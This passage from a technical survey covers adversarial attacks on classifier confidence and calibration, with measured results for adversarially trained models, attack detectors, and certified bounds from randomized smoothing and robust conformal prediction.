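From this they argue that the uncertainty span, the range of entropy an attacker can reach, shrinks at both ends. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so if adversarial training leaves fewer inputs that an attacker can push to the boundary, fewer can reach the maximum. At the low end, entropy starts higher, so an attacker must reduce it by more to reach a given value.

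The argument about the upper end is sound for two classes, but the one about the lower end is weaker because a higher starting entropy also gives the attacker more room to reduce it. For an input with z = 0.99, an ordinary network has an entropy of 0.06, so an overconfidence attack can lower it by at most 0.06. By the formula above, an adversarially trained network gives class A a probability of 0.79, with an entropy of 0.51. An attack that raises this probability by 0.2 lowers the entropy to 0.04, a fall of 0.47. The theory also takes β as given, so it does not show how much adversarial training reduces the attacker's power. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between attack and defence, and they offer it as a guide rather than a final theory.

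### The measured spans

Ledda and colleagues then measured 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows six of the models. A positive signed ECE means the model is underconfident, and a negative one means it is overconfident.

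| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean uncertainty span | Signed ECE, clean | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
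| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The mean spans on CIFAR-10 run from 0.335 to 0.920, or 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum entropy, excluding one model on which gradient attacks are unreliable. On ImageNet they run from 20 to 33 per cent. These models limit the attacker, but the leaderboard contains no undefended model for comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much adversarial training narrowed the span.

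Robust accuracy doesn't predict the span well either. Among the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the rank correlation between higher robust accuracy and a narrower span, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.44. The ResNet-18 in the table has the narrowest span of the 14 but the third-lowest robust accuracy. An operator who chooses a model for its robust accuracy therefore can't assume that its confidence is equally safe.

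Underconfidence explains much of the models' apparent resistance to overconfidence attacks. On clean data, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, and the other two had a signed ECE of only −0.01. For most of the underconfident models, an overconfidence attack brings average confidence closer to accuracy. For example, it reduces the RaWideResNet's signed ECE from 0.27 to 0.19. Only nine of the 23 models became overconfident on average under attack, which Ledda and colleagues count as robustness. However, raising a model's confidence in a wrong prediction is still dangerous, regardless of its average confidence.

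The three RobustBench models that Obadinma and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-100 already had a clean ECE between 0.137 and 0.190, and the maximum miscalibration attack raised it only to between 0.209 and 0.248. The models were 62 to 69 per cent accurate, and Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable where calibration matters. That may be too harsh on their calibration. Their clean ECE and KS errors are almost equal, which suggests that they are either consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident, and a single temperature could largely correct this. An assessor would have to attack the corrected models again.

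### Do different measures explain the conflict?

As with ensembles, part of the disagreement arises because Galil and El-Yaniv measured ranking while Ledda and colleagues measured entropy, and rescaling the logits changes only the entropy. Suppose a two-class model gives an input a margin of 0.8, and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2. The uncertainty span is 0.13. Multiplying every logit by three, to correct the model's underconfidence, widens the span to 0.42 but doesn't change the labels or the ranking, with or without the attack. An underconfident model can therefore have a narrow span even though its ranking is no more robust to attack.

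A rough calculation suggests that an attacker can reorder predictions by entropy even when the spans are narrow. For four of the CIFAR-10 models, clean entropies are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8, and the mean span is about 0.37. An attacker who raises the entropy of a right prediction and lowers that of a wrong one can typically reverse their order if their clean entropies differ by less than 0.37. With an even spread, about half of all pairs are that close.

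Ledda and colleagues also tested a ranking, and the adversarially trained models did better than the measures alone would explain. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, ranked them all by entropy, and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC for five of the six models fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, which is still better than chance. For the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. Undefended models had failed completely in the group's earlier tests.

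These results are worse for an operator than the AUROC suggests. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding unfamiliar images fell from about 0.3 to between 0.12 and 0.13 for the five better models, while random guessing would give 0.09. The attack also changed only the unfamiliar images, and raising the entropy of familiar ones too would have damaged the ranking further.

The choice of model probably explains more of the conflict. Xie and colleagues introduced AdvProp in 2019 to improve recognition of ordinary images, whereas developers submit models to RobustBench for their resistance to attack. One AdvProp network is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training in general. The RobustBench results, however, do not show how ACE would affect the ranking of right and wrong predictions. To find out, researchers could run ACE on those models and on undefended models of the same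 architecture, and report AURC beside the span. On present evidence, strong adversarial training reduces the damage, but the amount varies greatly between models, so an operator has to measure it for the model in use.

### Combining different networks

Attacks transfer only partly between models, so an operator might defend against them by averaging the outputs of two different architectures. Obadinma and colleagues tried this with a ResNet and a ViT on CIFAR-100, using underconfidence attacks built on the ViT alone. The black-box attack raised the pair's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.028 to 0.091, while the white-box attack raised it only to 0.048.

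The second result is probably the worse failure for the defence, although the low KS error makes it look like a success. Mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, while the KS error was only 0.014. The KS error is never smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, so accuracy must have been at most about 0.65, compared with at least 0.90 before the attack. Calibration stayed good because accuracy fell about as much as mean confidence. The attack had held the label fixed only on the ViT. Accuracy under the black-box version was also at most 0.80, so neither test was a true confidence-targeted attack on the pair.

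### Detecting altered inputs

A detector tries to recognise an attacked input before the system acts on it. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on attacks against a ResNet-50:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates, from an input's nearest neighbours, in how many directions the data spread out around it inside the network.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.
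- SpectralDefense breaks the image into repeating patterns of different widths and looks for unusual strengths.

Each feeds its measurements to a simple classifier trained to separate clean from attacked images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-100, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The black-box attack is Square Attack, and the white-box attack is PGD.

| Detector | Black-box, label | Black-box, underconfidence | Black-box, overconfidence | White-box, label | White-box, underconfidence | White-box, overconfidence |
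|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |

Confidence attacks are harder to detect than label attacks, but they can still be detected. LID's fall from 90.1 to 54.2 is the most striking result, but LID was already the weakest detector. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 90.2 on the same attack. On the traffic signs, it and SpectralDefense both scored about 95 against white-box underconfidence attacks.

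Galil and El-Yaniv argue that label attacks are easier to detect than confidence attacks because they need a larger change to cross the decision boundary, and because the classifier is suspiciously uncertain about inputs that have only just crossed it. A confidence attack can stop anywhere on the original side of the boundary. It also leaves the input with internal features typical of its predicted class, whereas a label attack gives an image of one class the internal features of another, or features that lie between the two. An overconfidence attack may even make the input look more typical of its predicted class.

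Obadinma and colleagues used GradCAM, which maps the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to study attacks on confidence. In examples where an attack had changed the confidence by at least ten percentage points, the maps hardly changed. A reviewer who uses the maps to check whether the network relies on the right object would therefore see nothing wrong.

Some of the fall in detection has simpler causes. The ordinary Square Attack starts with vertical stripes, a regular pattern that SpectralDefense should find easily. The confidence version omits them, but a label attacker could do the same. The black-box overconfidence attack finished after a median of one query, so many attacked images must have been almost identical to the originals, and failing to detect those matters little. The white-box figures fit the same explanation, because the overconfidence version keeps 80 per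 cent of its pixel updates and is nearly as easy to detect as a label attack, while the underconfidence version keeps 5 per cent.

The tests also favoured the defender in one respect, because the researchers tuned LID and the Mahalanobis detector separately for each case. An operator does not know which attack to expect, and an attacker who knows the detector can optimise the attack to evade it.

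Even a good detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. The Mahalanobis detector classified 80.5 per cent of images correctly against black-box underconfidence attacks. Suppose it is equally accurate on clean and attacked images, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked. It would flag about 80 attacked inputs and about 1,930 clean ones, so only 4 per cent of the flagged inputs would be real attacks. Sending every flagged input to a reviewer would create much of the extra work that an underconfidence attacker wants to cause.

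When an attack alters many inputs at once, monitoring mean confidence takes less work and is more reliable. The underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 lowered mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, a drop an operator would almost certainly notice. If the attacker alters only one input in a hundred, the mean falls by less than 0.005, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

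## Provable bounds on confidence under attack

A certificate is a proof that holds for every change within the budget, including untested ones. Most certificates cover only the label, so they offer no protection against attacks on confidence.

For the linear classifier from the first section, simple arithmetic proves that an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.01 cannot change the example image's label. The attacker can still move the confidence anywhere between 0.73 and 0.99. With K classes, a certified label implies only that the confidence is at least 1/K, so any tighter bound needs a separate proof.

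### Randomized smoothing

Deep networks are too complicated for that arithmetic. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by replacing it with a vote over noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the standard procedure:

1. Make a few copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and note the class that the network predicts most often.
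2. Classify a much larger number of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives that class. The bound usually holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and a certified radius.

The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. No change with an L2 length below R can alter the winner of the vote. The proof works for any network because a slightly altered image has nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so the share of votes can change only slowly.

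Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "stop sign". The lower bound p is then about 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.006, or one and a half steps on a 255-step scale.

The radius also has an upper limit. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) notes that large radii require a network trained specifically to handle the noise.

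### Bounding the average confidence

A vote ignores confidence, so a copy classified with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one classified with 99 per cent. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues found almost no correlation between the certified radius and the confidence score. Many ImageNet images had a large radius but a low score.

They therefore average the confidence over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If h̄(x) is the average probability of the predicted class, then for every change δ with an L2 length of at most R,

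Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) − R/σ) ≤ h̄(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) + R/σ).

With σ = 0.25, R = 0.1 and an average of 0.8, the attacker can't move the average outside the range from 0.67 to 0.89. (A real calculation also allows for sampling error in the average.)

This first bound assumes the worst case, in which every copy scores either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues' second bound uses the actual spread of the scores and is much tighter. Suppose half the copies score 0.7 and half score 0.9. The attacker can change the share of copies that score 0.9 from 50 per cent to between 34 and 66 per cent, but no copy scores below 0.7 or above 0.9, so the average stays between 0.77 and 0.83.

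An operator could use the lower bound to protect a confidence threshold. Suppose the operator wants to accept only images whose original confidence was at least 0.9, and an attacker may have moved them by up to 0.1. The original lies within 0.1 of the image received, so the operator calculates the lower bound around the received image and accepts it only if the bound is at least 0.9. By the first formula, this requires an average confidence of at least 0.954. An overconfidence attack then cannot get an image accepted if its original confidence was below 0.9. An underconfidence attack can still cause rejections, because only images with an original confidence of at least 0.981 are certain to be accepted.

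Wrong predictions that had high confidence before the attack still pass too. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about calibration.

Obadinma and colleagues applied the second bound to 100 CIFAR-100 images and to versions of them altered by underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. The average lower bound was somewhat lower after the underconfidence attack, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. The change in accuracy was clearer. The smoothed classifier labelled 74 per cent of the original images correctly, 59 per cent after the underconfidence attack and 76 per cent after the overconfidence attack. The attacks had preserved every label on the original network, but the smoothed model is a different classifier, and noise easily pushes an image across a decision boundary once an attack has moved the image close to it.

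The L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 19.4. This is about 20 times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level, so the similar bounds do not prove that smoothing contained the attack.

### Certified calibration

Proven ranges for individual scores do not directly show how badly calibrated a whole set of predictions can become. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, address this second problem. They first measured the threat with four variants of ACE. At a budget of 2/255, the strongest variant raised the ECE of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing a label. For an adversarially trained version, the highest value was 0.135, up from 0.090. (These figures use bins with equal numbers of predictions.)

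Their certificates start from predictions whose label cannot change within the radius and whose confidence zₙ must stay between two proven limits, lₙ and uₙ. Let cₙ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. They use a Brier score for the predicted label only, which is the average of (cₙ − zₙ)². Its largest possible value is

(1/N) Σₙ [cₙ × (1 − lₙ)² + (1 − cₙ) × uₙ²].

The Brier score is highest when the confidence of each correct prediction is at its lower limit and that of each wrong prediction is at its upper limit. For example, if ten predictions each have a confidence of 0.85, eight are correct, and the limits are 0.75 and 0.92, an attack can raise the score from 0.163 to at most 0.219. This maximum is exact for the given limits because each prediction contributes to the score separately. A real attack may raise the score less if it cannot push every confidence to its limit.

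The ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose an attacker can set the confidence of a correct prediction anywhere from 0.62 to 0.78 and that of a wrong prediction anywhere from 0.62 to 0.68, and each bin is 0.1 wide. The Brier score is highest when the correct prediction has confidence 0.62 and the wrong one 0.68. Both then fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.5 and a mean confidence of 0.65, so the ECE is only 0.15. If the attacker raises the correct prediction's confidence to 0.70, it moves to the next bin and the errors no longer cancel. The ECE rises to (0.30 + 0.68)/2 = 0.49, even though the correct prediction's error has shrunk.

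The attacker's best choice therefore depends on which bin each prediction lands in. Emde and colleagues express this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values:

maximise (1/N) Σₘ |Σₙ aₙₘ × (cₙ − zₙₘ)|.

Here aₙₘ is 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and zₙₘ is the prediction's confidence in that bin. Every prediction goes into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin's edges and the proven limits. The problem is solved with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates the groups of variables in turn and finished within minutes in the reported tests.

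Unlike the Brier bound, the result is approximate. ADMM can stop at a solution that is not the worst, in which case the reported "certified" error is too low. The danger is real, since another solver, based on gradients, returned values up to about 0.2 lower than ADMM's. An assessor who needs a true upper limit can use the average distance between confidence and outcome, which the ECE never exceeds:

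(1/N) Σₙ [cₙ × (1 − lₙ) + (1 − cₙ) × uₙ].

In the two-prediction example this gives 0.53, not far above the true maximum of 0.49.

Emde and colleagues tested smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At a radius of 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about double the clean value for lightly smoothed networks and less than 50 per cent above it for strongly smoothed ones. These calculations include only predictions whose label is certified at the given radius, so they exclude many of the inputs that would be easiest to attack.

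They also propose adversarial calibration training. It starts with a smoothed network that has already had adversarial training, searches each batch for changes to the images that make the network's calibration as bad as possible, and trains the network to label the changed images correctly. One version uses the Brier score for this search and the other uses the approximate ECE. The table compares the approximate ECE version with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It uses the best calibrated of the models whose certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct, certified label) is within three percentage points of the highest.

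| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Approximate worst ECE, ordinary | After calibration training | Worst Brier score, ordinary | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.209 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

The training helps mainly at the larger radii. The ECE values are computed with ADMM, so a lower value could in principle mean only that the solver performed worse, but the exact Brier bound fell as well. Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting model, which favours the new method, although further ordinary adversarial training did not match it. On ImageNet the effect was only 1 to 2 per cent. Even the improved CIFAR-10 model has a worst-case ECE of at least 0.4 at a radius of 0.5, so an operator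 could not rely on its confidence.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction guarantees that its set of labels contains the true one for a chosen share of inputs, called the coverage. The method takes four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits badly, such as 1 minus the label's softmax probability.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of n held-out examples.
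3. For a coverage of 1 − α, set a threshold τ at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of these scores. With 99 examples and a coverage of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most τ.

If τ is 0.85, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 0.15. An output of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a set of two classes. The guarantee holds for any classifier, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples, but attacked inputs do not meet this condition.

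An attacker can damage the prediction set without changing the predicted label. If the second class is the true one, lowering its probability from 0.24 to 0.14 removes it from the set, and coverage falls. Changing the output to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 instead puts all three labels in the set, which makes it useless. With three classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/3, so a correct prediction stays in the set as long as the attack preserves the label, and coverage can't fall below the classifier's accuracy. This guarantee doesn't hold if the attack can change the label.

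Wrong answers from peers can reduce a language model's coverage without any pixel-level attack. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four models with a coverage target of 90 per cent after showing them peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 61 per cent for Qwen, about 72 for Llama and about 74 for Mistral, but stayed near 90 for Gemma. Calibrating each model separately did not prevent the failures. Coverage fell most on questions where the model's original confidence was just above the threshold.

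### Restoring the coverage guarantee

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, combined the method with randomized smoothing. They average each label's score over noisy copies and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. An L2 change of at most ε can then raise the result by no more than ε/σ, so they add that amount to the threshold:

τ_adjusted = τ + ε/σ.

If the true label was in the set before the attack, it is still in the enlarged set afterwards. The drawback is that the set can also grow for an image nobody has attacked. In the example, applying Φ⁻¹ to the threshold of 0.85 gives 1.04. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the adjustment adds 0.5, and converting back gives 0.938. A class now needs an average probability of only 0.062 to enter the set, so the third class, at 0.09, joins the other two.

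Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee. The proof uses the true average over all possible noise, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of copies, and the original method makes no allowance for the error. Their repair, RSCP+, includes a label if its estimated average score ŝ satisfies

ŝ − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ), with b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

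where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the accepted chance of error in each estimate. The threshold τ also has to come from a slightly higher quantile.

The repair can make the sets useless. With 1,000 copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.059. If we keep τ at 0.85 for simplicity, the set in the example admits any label with a score up to 1.03, and because no score exceeds 1, it always contains every label. With 100,000 copies the limit falls to 0.947, but the operator needs 100 times as many runs of the network.

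Yan and colleagues found that the repaired method often returned the full set of labels. They reduced the sets in two ways. One changes the spacing of the scores but not their order, so that fewer lie near the threshold and raising it admits fewer labels. The other trains the network for use with the robust procedure. The sets became up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. If the original sets contained every label, the best results correspond to about 2 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000. On ImageNet, a reviewer would still have most of the work of finding the right label.

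Later methods aim to reduce the computation or avoid smoothing. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses neural network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output from its weights. This method needs no noise and can handle norms other than L2, but it requires full access to the network and generally suits only smaller networks. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also covers data made of zeros and ones, for which smoothing flips entries at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

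### The cost of a guarantee

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes computing time as the main weakness of smoothing. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski report an ImageNet test that passed each image through the network 2,000 times, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. At an L2 radius of 0.14, the method certified 70.1 per cent of the images, and 56.1 per cent were both certified and correctly labelled.

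That radius is very small for an image of this size. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.52, about 11 times the certified radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the ImageNet attacks described earlier.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 1,950 certification passes with a one-pass test tuned on unlabelled examples. It approved 56.1 per cent of the images. The guarantee is weaker because it only limits the share of all inputs, on average, that the test approves even though an attack has changed their label. They set this limit at 5 per cent, so if the test approves 56 per cent of inputs, up to 9 per cent of the approvals could be wrong, and these errors could all fall on one class or group of people. A second version runs the full certificate on images that the first test rejects. It approved 72.4 per cent but needed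 829 passes per image. Both versions certify only the label, so an operator who relies on confidence would still need a separate bound.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The ResNet that Obadinma and colleagues smoothed was 88.1 per cent accurate without noise and 74 per cent accurate with it, though the second figure comes from a sample of only 100 images. The network had apparently not been trained on noisy images, and such training would have made the drop smaller.

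Every bound based on smoothing applies to the smoothed model, not the network inside it. To benefit from the bounds, an operator has to deploy the smoothed model, set the acceptance threshold on its averaged scores, and run the extra passes for every input.
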